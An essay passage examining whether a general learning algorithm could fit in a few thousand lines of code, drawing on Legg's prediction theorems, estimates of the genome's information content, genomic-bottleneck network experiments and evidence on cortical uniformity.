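None of this rules out a program of a few thousand lines. The theorem allows a 5,000-line program, which is roughly 400,000 bits, to learn every sequence of complexity up to about its own length. Legg's construction comes close to that limit. If its fixed code took 300 lines, it would have room for a value of h that covers all programs of up to about 376,000 bits, or 4,700 lines. Such a program exists, and in the limit it learns to predict the output of any program nearly as long as itself, but nobody could write it, because nobody knows h, and nobody could run it either. The theorem does rule out a 5,000-line program that learns to predict everything a 30,000-line program could print.

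People fall far short of this standard. A modern stream cipher scrambles a message by combining it with a stream of bits that looks random. A few dozen lines of code and a 256-bit key generate the stream, so its complexity is at most a few thousand bits, yet no person can learn to predict it. Since people are the usual example of general intelligence, general intelligence can't require learning every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits, let alone 400,000.

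The sights and sounds a person learns from over a lifetime certainly have a complexity far above 400,000 bits, because they are full of accidental detail. A learner that could handle every sequence of that complexity would need an enormous amount of code. But a learner only has to handle the kinds of sequence that the world produces, and simple predictors can learn complex sequences with the right kind of structure.

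Legg also proved that only sequences that are slow to compute demand complex predictors, which removes most of the threat to the compact view. One fixed, short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the first n bits in fewer than 2^n steps once n is large enough. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts using the first one whose output matches. It doesn't need to know h, because it stops each program at the time limit. The sequence that always does the opposite of what this predictor predicts isn't a counterexample, because computing it takes longer than the limit allows.

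Any program that prints a sequence that needs a complex predictor must therefore exceed the limit of 2^n steps again and again. At n = 400 the limit is about 10^120 steps, far more than could have been done since the Big Bang if every atom in the observable universe were a fast computer. Legg described such sequences as "practically impossible to compute". The argument would also work with a limit that grows much faster than 2^n.

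Later work has extended what a single program can cover. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) restates an old theorem that no algorithm can identify every computable function from examples of its inputs and outputs, but also shows that an algorithm can do so for all functions computable within polynomial time, or within exponential time. In *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, Leshem (2026) constructed a predictor whose average error on any sequence is, in the long run, no worse than that of any primitive-recursive predictor. In a primitive-recursive program, the number of times each loop repeats is set before the loop starts. Such programs include almost every calculation people do in practice. The new predictor uses a compact method that lists these programs, brings them in one at a time, and gives more weight to those that have predicted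 well. Leshem notes that the same approach works for any class of predictors that a program can list and run, but that no computable predictor can match all the computable ones.

Natural data might not be computable. Sterkenburg considers it hard to evaluate the assumption that they are, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature does not seem subject to statisticians' computability restrictions. But if a sequence isn't computable, no program of any length can learn it in Legg's sense, so this possibility gives no reason to prefer long programs to short ones.

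A more realistic danger is an opponent with a copy of the predictor's code. The opposite sequence for a practical predictor is practical to compute, so such an opponent could beat it every time in a guessing game. The predictor could limit the damage by randomizing its guesses in a way the opponent can't foresee. A person whose brain someone had copied exactly would have the same problem without being unintelligent.

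### Short learners and long trained models

Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, even though the theorem is sometimes taken to mean that capable AI systems must be complicated. Wyeth expects such an algorithm to turn into something that looks like noise as it learns. In applying the theorem to large language models, Wyeth distinguishes the training code, which is fairly simple, from the trained model, which is highly complicated and can pick up new patterns from the text it is given.

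Legg's theorem is compatible with both descriptions. If the predictor is the training code, which receives all the data as one long sequence, only the code counts towards K(p). If it is the finished model, the weights count too. But a large K(p) doesn't show that a model is powerful in Legg's sense, since a program can be complex without containing the information needed to predict the hard sequences.

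The theorem does little to answer the practical question. Legg's short predictor runs about 2^(n+1) programs for 2^(n+1) steps each to make one guess after n bits of data, or 2^(2n+2) steps in total. A computer that does 10^18 steps a second would need about five seconds per guess after 30 bits, and more than ten times the age of the universe after 60 bits. The short predictor supports thesis 1 but not thesis 2, which requires a program that people can run. Legg suggested limiting the resources of both the sequences and the predictors, and studying how quickly a predictor learns as well as whether it ever does, but he expected that analysis to be much harder.

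Sterkenburg advises designers to think hard about which inductive bias to choose. He is sceptical of the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction instead, because any computable method counts as an approximation to it under some programming language. Legg's theorem sets no minimum length for a program whose bias suits the real world, because it applies only to learners that must succeed on every sequence up to a given complexity.

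## What the size of the genome implies

A newborn baby already has a learner whose inductive bias suits the real world, and the inherited instructions for building it fit inside a fertilised egg. The length of those instructions seems to limit how complicated the learner can be. The argument runs:

1. The genome specifies the design of the newborn brain, including whatever procedure the brain learns with.
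2. The genome is small.
3. So the design is small.

This is an argument for thesis 3, that the brain's own core algorithm is short. Whether it succeeds depends on what counts as small. The figure to compare with is about 50 KB, the compressed size of a 5,000-line program.

### Narrowing down the genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome takes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 MB. That is 15,500 times the size of the compressed program.

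Raw length is a poor guide, though, since an onion has about five times as much DNA as a person. According to Malmesbury (2025), in *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, natural selection maintains only about 10 per cent of the human genome, and the rest changes at random with no noticeable consequences. Malmesbury puts the maintained part at 155 MB, counting the copies from both parents. The two copies differ at only about one letter in a thousand, so the second adds very little, and 77.5 MB is a fairer figure. The true share could be somewhat higher than 10 per cent, because a search for unchanged sequences misses DNA that keeps its function while its letters change.

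Nobody knows how much of this concerns the brain. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil assumed half, which would leave 39 MB, but his own estimates for the whole genome were lower. In *One Half an Argument*, an essay on the website Edge, he estimated that the genome contains 23 million bytes of useful information. By 2010 his estimate was 50 million, with 25 million for the brain, which he equated with a million lines of code. At 80 bits per line, 25 million bytes would be 2.5 million lines.

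Kurzweil attributed the reduction to lossless compression of repeated sequences, but even the best compression programs shrink the human genome by only about a fifth, so he must also discard DNA to reach 50 million bytes. His figure is in effect an estimate of how much of the genome matters, and it agrees fairly well with 77.5 MB.

### The difference between people and chimpanzees

Nielsen counts only the genetic differences between people and chimpanzees, which come to about 125 million base pairs. At two bits each, that is 250 million bits, and Nielsen assigns half of them to the brain for the sake of argument. That half, 125 million bits or 15.6 MB, is equivalent to about 25 million words of English.

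He compares this with the brain's wiring. Describing 100 trillion connections with ten numbers each would take about 70 quadrillion bits, roughly half a billion times as many. The genome therefore can't specify each connection and must encode general rules for forming them.

Most of the 125 million differences probably have nothing to do with intelligence. About half arose in the chimpanzee's ancestors rather than ours. If a tenth of the others lie in DNA that selection maintains, and half of those affect the brain, then at two bits per letter 6.25 million bits remain, or 78,000 lines. The true figure could be several times higher or lower. A tenth may be too many, since selection removes most changes to working DNA, but two bits per letter leaves out the information about where each change occurred.

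A different method gives an even smaller number. Malmesbury cites a 1960s estimate by the geneticist Motoo Kimura that our ancestors have gained about 0.2 bits of genetic information per year since the Cambrian period. Over the roughly 5 million years since the split from chimpanzees, that rate would add a million bits for the whole body. Half of that would be about 6,250 lines of code. Kimura's rate is a very rough average over hundreds of millions of years, so it may not apply to the human lineage.

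| What the figure covers | Size | Multiple of 50 KB | Lines at 80 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 775 MB | 15,500 | 77.5 million |
| The tenth that selection maintains | 77.5 MB | 1,550 | 7.75 million |
| Half of that tenth, for the brain | 39 MB | 775 | 3.9 million |
| Kurzweil's figure for the brain | 25 MB | 500 | 2.5 million |
| Nielsen's human–chimpanzee difference | 15.6 MB | about 310 | 1.6 million |
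| Human line only, in maintained DNA | 0.8 MB | about 16 | 78,000 |
| Kimura's rate over 5 million years | 62.5 KB | 1.25 | 6,250 |

The last three rows measure an addition to an ape's brain, so they support the compact view less than they appear to. A software update can be tiny even when the program it modifies is huge. Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in the part that chimpanzees lack, but admits he has no compelling argument for this. If the core algorithm is much older than our species, the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't measure its length.

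The figures for a whole brain are at least hundreds of times larger than 50 KB, so the genome alone doesn't establish that a few thousand lines would be enough. Those figures are upper limits, and a 5,000-line core could easily fit within 39 MB that also includes instructions for growing neurons, breathing and vomiting, but the arithmetic doesn't show that such a core exists. It does refute the idea that a comparable system would need trillions of lines, which is the idea Kurzweil said he was arguing against.

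A small genome does not have to contain elegant principles either. In a 2011 debate, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from the same numbers that the brain is a simpler artefact than Windows Vista, and guessed that it embodies about a thousand deep mathematical insights. In *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, Chris Hallquist (2012) objected that engineers told to shrink an operating system might use tricks that work only for that system, such as making one piece of code serve several purposes. Some readers replied that getting so much power from so little code is what insight means.

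At this scale, Hallquist's argument is stronger. If a specialised mechanism takes 50 lines, 39 MB has room for more than 77,000 of them. Minsky pointed to hundreds of brain regions, and that space could hold a hundred mechanisms for each.

### What the cell, the womb and the world add

In 2010, the biologist PZ Myers disputed the first premise, that the genome specifies the brain's design. Kurzweil had suggested that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the human brain, and Myers called his premise "utterly false" in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Myers described the genome as data and development as the program. In his account, the genome holds molecular tools and some conditional logic, and the brain takes shape as billions of cells interact with one another and their surroundings.

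One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which he says Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes of code. Understanding what RHEB does requires knowing how it acts on other proteins, and biologists had to find that out by experiment.

This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could work out the brain by reading DNA. But as Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) pointed out, Kurzweil and Myers agreed that nobody could, and the limit that the genome's size puts on the brain's complexity is a separate question. Working out what a short description produces can take an immense amount of calculation. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of most known proteins, a problem Myers listed as unsolved, but this didn't change the number of bits in the genome.

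Myers has a stronger point, which is that information may enter from elsewhere. An inequality like the one for a trained network's weights shows where it could come from:

K(B) ≤ |G| + K(R) + K(E) + |s| + c

B is the newborn brain, G the genome, R the machinery that reads it, E whatever reaches the embryo from outside, and s the outcomes of chance events. Interactions between cells have no separate term because, when a process follows fixed rules, the shortest description of its result is no longer than a description of the rules and the inputs.

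The reading machinery R includes the egg and the womb, without which DNA does nothing. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, replies that the genome encodes this machinery too, since human DNA contains the instructions for ribosomes, enzymes and wombs. This answer is not quite complete, because every cell comes from an earlier cell, much as a compiler written in its own language needs an existing compiler to build it. An alien with a printout of the genome and no knowledge of Earth's biochemistry therefore could not make a baby.

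Even so, the machinery that reads DNA is very unlikely to contain the design of the brain, since yeast has nearly the same machinery and no neurons. Malmesbury also doubts that the cell's other structures hold much design information, because evolution doesn't work on them as it works on DNA.

The genome relies on the chemistry of cells to build a brain, which makes the conversion from genome size to lines of code less certain. A program that grew a brain from its DNA would have to simulate that chemistry. A programmer would instead write the learning procedure directly, but the Python version might not be as short as the version in DNA.

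In his second reply, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), Myers compared the argument to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding how little information it takes to create operating systems, games and Microsoft Word. He is right that the count doesn't measure the information in Word, which came from programmers and not from the processor. But the processor's design does limit how complicated the processor itself is. The newborn brain is like the processor, and what a person later learns is like the software. Kurzweil invited the objection by talking about simulating the human brain, because a working adult brain needs both.

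Hallquist raised a milder version of the same issue, that a simple genome could still produce a complicated brain by drawing on the environment. This matters a great deal for copying a particular person's mind, but much less for how much code a learning algorithm needs, because a machine can get the environment's contribution from training data.

The genome may also rely on information that the environment supplies. If every child reliably encounters faces, speech and falling objects, the genome can leave out a description of them and include instructions for using whatever the brain learns from them. A few bits could then produce something elaborate that all people share. An artificial learner with a short program would need experiences regular enough to supply what the program leaves out.

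The last term is chance. Myers wrote that every pyramidal neuron, the most common type in the cortex, is as unique as a snowflake, and that these differences matter but are not in the genome. A description of one particular brain would have to include them. But general intelligence can't depend on one particular set of these differences, because identical twins have the same genome and different fine wiring, and both grow up intelligent. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) argues that random wiring raises fitness by making individuals differ. Even if it does, the genome needs only a short rule to make cells vary at random.

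### Intricate results from short codes

A common reply to the genome argument is that simple rules can produce intricate things. Video games do this with procedural generation, in which a program builds an entire landscape from one number, the seed. Rabii and Cook (2023), in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, proved that the Kolmogorov complexity of the most complex thing a generator can produce is tied to the number of different things it can produce. The reason is easy to see. If a generator has N possible outputs, anyone can describe one of them by giving the generator and the output's number in the list, so

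K(output) ≤ K(generator) + log₂ N + c.

With a 32-bit seed, the landscape can contain at most 32 bits more than the program, however intricate it looks.

It takes little information to generate an intricate structure, but more to specify a particular useful one. One reply to Malmesbury illustrates this with the game *Minecraft*, which generates each world from a seed. A player who wants a structure that takes 100 bits to specify at a chosen spot would have to try about 2^100 seeds to find one that produces it. Similarly, random DNA makes proteins that fold in complicated ways but do nothing useful. If the brain needs a specific connection that chemistry doesn't favour, such as one that makes a starving animal use less energy for heat, some part of the genome has to specify it.

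The objection that genes act in combination fails for a similar reason. People have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and if each could simply be on or off, there would be 2^20,000 patterns. But specifying which pattern belongs in which cell takes information, which has to be in the DNA too. Random patterns are the exception. For example, vertebrate neurons switch on varying combinations of genes for proteins called protocadherins, which give each cell a label that its own branches recognise and avoid. This produces an enormous variety of labels from very little information in the DNA, because it doesn't matter which cell gets which label.

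This argument does not require the genome to be a blueprint. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) describes the genome as a compressed generative model. In this model, genes are nodes in a network, and their effects on one another are weighted links. Evolution sets the weights, and development uses them to produce an organism. This account is consistent with most of what Myers says about how development works, but it still treats the genome as a compressed description.

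### Experiments with an artificial genome

A list of the connections in the human cortex would need at least 10^15 bits, five or six orders of magnitude more than the human genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, whose wiring fits in about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a working neural network can be compressed into a small "genome".

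Their method uses a small network, the g-network, to generate the weights of a large one, the p-network.

1. Give every neuron in the p-network a binary label, which stands for the molecules on its surface.
2. Feed the labels of two neurons into the g-network. Its output is the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair fills in the whole p-network.
3. Train the p-network briefly on a task.
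4. Adjust the g-network so that its outputs come closer to the trained weights, generate a new p-network from it, and go back to step 3.

For recognising handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the researchers repeated this 500 times. They then measured how well the generated network performed "at birth", before any training of its own. Random guessing would score 10 per cent on both image tasks in the table.

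| Task | Weights in the full network | Compression | Accuracy at birth | Ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy before training fell to chance, so the genome had encoded the arrangement of the weights and not just their typical sizes. The method also worked on video games. A *BeamRider* network compressed 492-fold played almost perfectly from the first episode, and performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

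For a simulated running cheetah, the compression was only 4.9-fold, but it improved the cheetah's movement. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled on their heads or slid on their backs. Cheetahs produced with compression ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50 per cent.

These results about innate skill are impressive, but they offer less support for a compact learner. On the photographs, the generated networks started higher up the same learning curve as random ones but learned no faster. A genome from the digit task slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. Transfer between tasks worked in one case, where a network whose first two layers came from the photograph genome learned to read house numbers faster than one with the same layers copied directly. In every experiment, Shuvaev and colleagues supplied the learning rule themselves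 rather than encoding it in the genome, and they leave evolving it along with the wiring for future work.

The 322-fold digit genome has 1,973 parameters, which at 32 bits each take up about 63,000 bits, or 790 lines of code. Six skills of this size would nearly fill 50 KB, while 39 MB would hold almost 5,000. A genome of human size therefore has ample room for many inborn abilities, as Minsky's side would expect.

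The compression also falls well short of what a cortex requires. In principle, the smallest possible g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, because ten billion neurons need labels of only 34 binary digits. It is unclear whether wiring that simple could do what a cortex does. Real development is also partly random, whereas the g-network always produces the same weights. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version that stores a probability distribution for each weight and draws the values at random.

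In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues applied the idea to a network that grows by adding copies of one module. They trained a module of 20 to 80 neurons on a small memory task, such as reporting whether the last two bits of a stream contained an odd number of ones. Then they added a copy of the module for the last three bits, another for the last four, and so on. The copies were identical inside, and only the connections between them and to the output still had to be learned.

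The number of trainable parameters rose with every module when the researchers trained the connections between modules directly, but stayed almost constant when a small g-network generated those connections. The generated networks still handled sequences of up to 40 bits. Networks with small modules also withstood random damage to their connections better. The g-network produced similar wiring for each new module, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.90 between modules, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 under direct training.

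Both tasks are simple memory exercises in which each step resembles the one before, so repetition was bound to help. But the same kind of repetition might explain how the human brain came to be about three times the size of a chimpanzee's with so few genetic changes. If one kind of module can do many kinds of work, the brain could have grown by adding copies of it, which would take almost no extra genetic information.

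## Whether the cortex runs one learning algorithm

If the human brain grew by adding copies of one module, the neocortex is the most likely place to find them. It is a folded sheet of neurons, two to four millimetres thick, that forms most of the brain's outer surface, and people use it to see, move, speak and plan. Most of it has six layers of cells, with similar connections between the layers almost everywhere. Early in the twentieth century, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann divided it into several dozen areas by the types and density of their cells.

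In 1978, the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all these areas work on the same principle, and that an area's job depends on what it is connected to. His unit was the column, a bundle of cells that runs through all the layers. Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012), in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, estimate that a large column has about 60,000 cells and a thousand times as many connections, most of them no more than a couple of millimetres long. The general idea, now called cortical uniformity, is that all parts of the cerebral cortex run roughly the same algorithm with different settings, wiring and inputs.

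Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot before turning to brain research, brought the idea to many AI researchers with the 2004 book *On Intelligence*. Hawkins accepts that cortical areas differ but thinks they have a huge amount in common.

### Uniformity and learning from scratch

Jacob Cannell took a stronger position in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). Cannell's universal learning machine starts with a mild inductive bias, a reward system and a learning procedure. In Cannell's account, the genome adds a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and the brain learns every other significant mental skill. Cannell contrasted this with the view of the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who see the mind as a "crowded zoo" of evolved programs, each for a problem our ancestors had to solve, such as recognising faces or watching for predators.

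Steven Byrnes hypothesises that the cortex, the striatum (which lies beneath the cortex and helps to select actions) and the cerebellum (which helps to coordinate movement) all learn from scratch. Their learning rule is innate, but their outputs are useless until they have learned. These parts make up about 90 per cent of the brain's volume. He contrasts them with the brainstem and hypothalamus, which work from birth and supply the rest of the brain with signals for what is good or bad.

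Learning from scratch does not imply uniformity. Byrnes points out that a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still learn from scratch. At 50 lines each, those algorithms would take 2.5 million lines, which would use up all of Kurzweil's 25 MB for the brain. But uniformity makes learning from scratch more likely. If the same algorithm handles both vision and language, learning is the obvious explanation for how those areas came to do such different things.

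Newborn babies provide some independent evidence. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who study infant development, argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, but takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. The brainstem can manage fairly complicated behaviour without the cortex. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the mouse run away.

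Byrnes also points to granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in a great many combinations. Within a small cluster, each cell seems to receive its signals at random, so the neurons that receive the mixture can't use it until they have learned what it means. This is a good argument for the cerebellum, where granule cells are extremely common, but it is less clear that the cortex mixes its inputs at random.

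### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

The best-known evidence for uniformity comes from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, describe how they made the auditory cortex of ferrets respond to light:

1. One day after a ferret's birth, they cut the nerve fibres that carry signals from the ears to the auditory thalamus, a relay station on the way to the auditory cortex.
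2. They destroyed the superior colliculus, where many fibres from the eyes normally end.
3. As the ferret grew, fibres from its eyes grew into the auditory thalamus instead, which passed their signals to the auditory cortex along its usual connections.
4. When the ferret was an adult, they showed it striped patterns at various angles and recorded the activity of its auditory cortex.

In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle. Neurons that prefer the same angle form patches, and at points called pinwheels, the patches for different angles meet like slices of a pie. The same kind of map formed in the rewired auditory cortex. Its neurons responded as selectively to angle as those in a normal visual cortex, but the map was cruder, with larger, less regular patches and 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre instead of 4.5. The auditory cortex of two normal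 ferrets did not respond to the patterns.

The connections within the cortex had changed too. A dye injected at one spot marked about 12 clusters of connected cells in both the rewired cortex and the normal visual cortex, but only about 4 in a normal auditory cortex. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, an earlier paper from the same laboratory, reports that the auditory cortex of rewired ferrets contained a two-dimensional map of the retina instead of the usual one-dimensional map of sound frequency.

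To find out whether the ferrets could see with this cortex, the laboratory rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond differently to light and sound. When it then showed them lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered, they gave the response they had learned for light. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes the checks that followed. Destroying the normal visual pathway on the rewired side made little difference. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex left the ferrets largely unable to detect the light, though they still responded to sound. The ferrets could also tell coarser stripes from finer ones using the rewired pathway, but its acuity was lower than that of normal vision.

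Poor vision doesn't prove that the auditory cortex runs a different algorithm. The surgery was crude, and most of the fibres that reached the auditory cortex came from a different class of retinal cell than the one that supplies the visual cortex.

Makin and Krakauer argue that the ferrets' auditory cortex did not acquire a new kind of computation. Detecting a light is a simple task, they say, and an area that detects sounds may already be able to do it. Sur's laboratory had suggested that the primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". Their argument counts against the idea that an area can change what it computes, but it supports uniformity, at least for the areas that first receive signals from the senses. The other rewiring experiment that Dean and colleagues cite, which directed visual signals into the touch cortex of hamsters,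 was also limited to these areas. Nobody knows whether the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning, would develop a visual map if it received the same input.

Two areas could also have similar neurons and run different algorithms. Dean and colleagues list several learning algorithms that produce features like those in the sensory areas, including sparse coding, which represents each input with a few active units, and two kinds of neural network. None is clearly better than the others. Cannell nevertheless calls this a "computational proof" of the one-algorithm hypothesis, arguing that it shows the data determine what a general learner becomes.

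### The visual cortex of blind people

People who are blind from birth provide a natural version of the ferret experiment. Their visual cortex responds to sound and touch, such as when they read Braille. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled the number of errors that blind readers made. Makin and Krakauer are cautious about this result because the effects of the pulses spread to other parts of the brain. Pulses over the back of the head also impaired reading more than pulses over the area that handles touch from the reading hand, so they may have disrupted the understanding of words instead of the sense of touch.

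One explanation is that each area keeps its usual task and gets its information from another sense. An area that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people responds to the feel of hand shapes in blind people. In deaf cats, cooling an area that normally locates sounds left them almost unable to locate things by sight on the opposite side, while cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect. The visual cortex also evidently kept its task in children born with cataracts, since children as old as 12 could see some things immediately after surgeons removed the cataracts, and were susceptible to optical illusions.

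A rival explanation is that any part of the cortex can initially take on a wide range of tasks, and its connections and experience determine which. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this. In people born blind, the visual cortex responds more strongly to sentences with more complicated grammar, and its response to arithmetic depends on the problems' difficulty. Those with stronger responses also do better on grammar tasks. Xiao and colleagues accept that nobody has conclusively shown that the area performs a new computation. But they argue that such selective responses can't be explained merely by the brain amplifying weak inputs that sighted people also have.

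Reading may involve some of both. *Repetition Suppression for Mirror Images of Objects and Not Braille Letters* (2026) reports that in people born blind, the usual reading area still helps process words, but other regions distinguish letters from their mirror images.

A single cortical learning algorithm is compatible with either explanation. If the visual cortex does process grammar, the same tissue can do very different tasks, as Mountcastle's proposal implies. If each area keeps its task, the cause could be a specialised algorithm, or it could be innate wiring that brings the area similar information from whichever senses are available.

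### Similar abilities from differently built brains

Birds have no six-layered neocortex, yet crows and parrots solve some problems as well as apes do. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago. In both groups, one kind of neuron receives sensory signals from the thalamus, another combines them, and a third sends the results to other parts of the brain.

*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) traced when and where these neurons form in chicks, mice and geckos. The neurons formed in different places and at different times, and the excitatory neurons of chicks and mice used different sets of genes. Only the inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other cells, were much alike. The researchers concluded that the circuits evolved separately and came to do similar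 work. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025) also found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, whereas many excitatory types have diverged. Within the bird brain, two regions with different embryonic origins become more alike in their gene activity late in development.

These results suggest that six layers and the mammalian types of excitatory neuron aren't necessary for much of what birds and mammals can both do. The results don't show how many learning algorithms are involved, because the researchers compared how the circuits form and which genes they use, not how they learn. Birds and mammals may have separately evolved the same algorithm, or different algorithms that do similar work.

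The comparison does weaken one argument against uniformity. If circuits as different as a chick's and a mouse's can do equivalent work, the much smaller differences between two areas of one cortex are weak evidence that those areas run different algorithms.

### Ten computations or one

Thomas Dean defended the single-algorithm hypothesis, with some qualifications, in 2012, but two years later he co-wrote the best-known case against it. In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) observed that neuroscientists still had not agreed on whether the cortex contains one repeated circuit, nearly four decades after the idea was first proposed. In the accompanying *Frequently Asked Questions*, they added that there was little evidence that uniform designs could explain what the cortex does in simple mammals, let alone language and abstract thought. They suggested that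 the cortex may perform a variety of computations, and listed ten of them.

In *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, Byrnes (2020) tried to account for all ten with one algorithm. In this proposal, the cortex builds many small models, each predicting when other models or inputs will be active. Compatible models can combine, as "purple" and "jar" do in "purple jar". The cortex searches for combinations that predict well and serve the animal's goals.

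| Computation | How one common algorithm might provide it |
|---|---|
| Classifying sights and sounds quickly | Fast, rough connections pick out the most promising models |
| Recognising patterns in space and time | Models exchange predictions until they agree |
| Coding inputs efficiently | Each incoming connection converts signals into a standard format |
| Working memory | Active models fade gradually instead of switching off |
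| Making decisions | Reward learning outside the cortex strengthens some models, and contradictory models suppress each other |
| Routing information | Each model sends its predictions to particular places, perhaps with extra machinery for timing |
| Adjusting sensitivity to the overall level of activity | Every area does this |
| Putting events in order | Every model can include a sequence |
| Representing and transforming quantities | Groups of neurons do this throughout the cortex |
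| Binding a value to a variable, such as a word to the role of subject | Models for words combine with models for grammatical roles |

Byrnes later added a warning that the post contains mistakes and confusions. Several of its answers are guesses, and none is a working program. The proposed algorithm has many parts, including a method of converting signals, possible machinery for timing and a reward system outside the cortex. Marcus and colleagues could reasonably count these parts as several algorithms.

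For code length, though, the number of different computations matters less than whether the genome has to describe them separately for each area. If every area used the same ten routines, and each took 50 lines, the total would be only 500 lines.

### Differences between areas and structure before experience

The areas of the cortex differ physically. The primary visual cortex of primates has more layers than most areas, while the motor cortex has very few of the small cells that fill the fourth layer elsewhere. Large spindle-shaped neurons occur only in certain areas, including some that people use to judge value and notice errors.

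Some structure also appears before an animal has seen anything. Neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to lines at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids experimenters have kept closed. This structure could still be learned, because waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina before the eyes open. Blocking these waves disrupts the development of the visual cortex. Mice with a mutation that makes the waves less orderly have abnormal responses in their visual neurons and fail to track moving stripes.

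The cortex may therefore learn from the waves much as it later learns from images. Because the genome produces the waves, the instructions for making them count toward the length of the core algorithm, but a simple wave generator needn't take much code.

Other structure seems not to depend on activity. Sharma and colleagues note that the bands of visual cortex that favour one eye can develop without any input from the retina. The map of preferred angles also withstands later interference. When experimenters covered a young animal's eyes in turn, so that it never saw with both at once, the two eyes still ended up with matching maps. Makin and Krakauer cite an experiment in which fish developed working visual circuits without any activity, although fish have no neocortex.

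The genome therefore probably supplies a rough layout as well as a learning rule. This is consistent with the cortex being uniform. It is also consistent with the cortex learning from scratch, as long as the layout produces no useful behaviour until the cortex has learned something.

### When a setting becomes a different algorithm

Supporters of uniformity regard the differences between areas as settings, like the numbers an engineer chooses before training a neural network. But if any difference could count as a setting, no observation could count against uniformity. Byrnes suggests a test based on intermediate forms. Nobody could turn a list-sorting program into a logic-puzzle solver in small steps and have a useful program at every step. An engineer can, however, shrink part of a neural network one unit at a time and have a working learner at every stage. The cortex similarly has a fairly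 smooth range of forms between its older parts, which have three layers, and the parts with six.

This test isn't conclusive. Brain tissue could contain two algorithms in gradually changing proportions, and every mixture might be useful.

Description length offers a more exact test. Take the shortest program for one area and count the extra bits it would take to turn it into a program for another area. If the number is small, the areas differ only in their settings. If it is nearly as large as the length of the second program, they run different algorithms. For the whole cortex,

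K(cortex) ≤ |A| + |settings| + |wiring| + c,

where A is the shared algorithm and the wiring is the inherited plan of which areas connect to which.

Suppose one side of the cortex has 180 areas, a common estimate, and each area has 20 settings of 8 bits. The settings come to 28,800 bits, or 360 lines of code. A table of which areas connect to which needs 180 × 180 = 32,400 bits, or another 405 lines. Both would easily fit in a 5,000-line program. But if the genome specified connections among 2,000 small regions, the table would need 4 million bits, or 50,000 lines, unless a simple rule could generate it. Byrnes did not know how detailed the inherited wiring is, but doubted that it contributes much to human intelligence.

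Nobody can do this calculation for the real cortex, because nobody has the programs. More rewiring experiments might help. Byrnes expects visual cortex connected to motor nerves would learn to control movement, though not quite as well as motor cortex does. A complete failure would be evidence for different algorithms, but moderately poor performance could simply mean the settings were wrong for the task.

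### One algorithm could still be long

If the cortex is uniform, one description in the genome is enough for many areas, but the part of the genome that specifies the brain is large enough to hold a shared algorithm millions of lines long.

Cannell gives two reasons to expect a short algorithm. Cells use energy to copy every extra bit of DNA, and evolution finds short solutions exponentially more easily than long ones. The first reason is weak, because our cells already copy a great deal of DNA that seems to do nothing. The second is better, but evolution builds on earlier solutions instead of searching from nothing, so it could have assembled a long algorithm gradually. Cannell admits that these considerations are hard to quantify.

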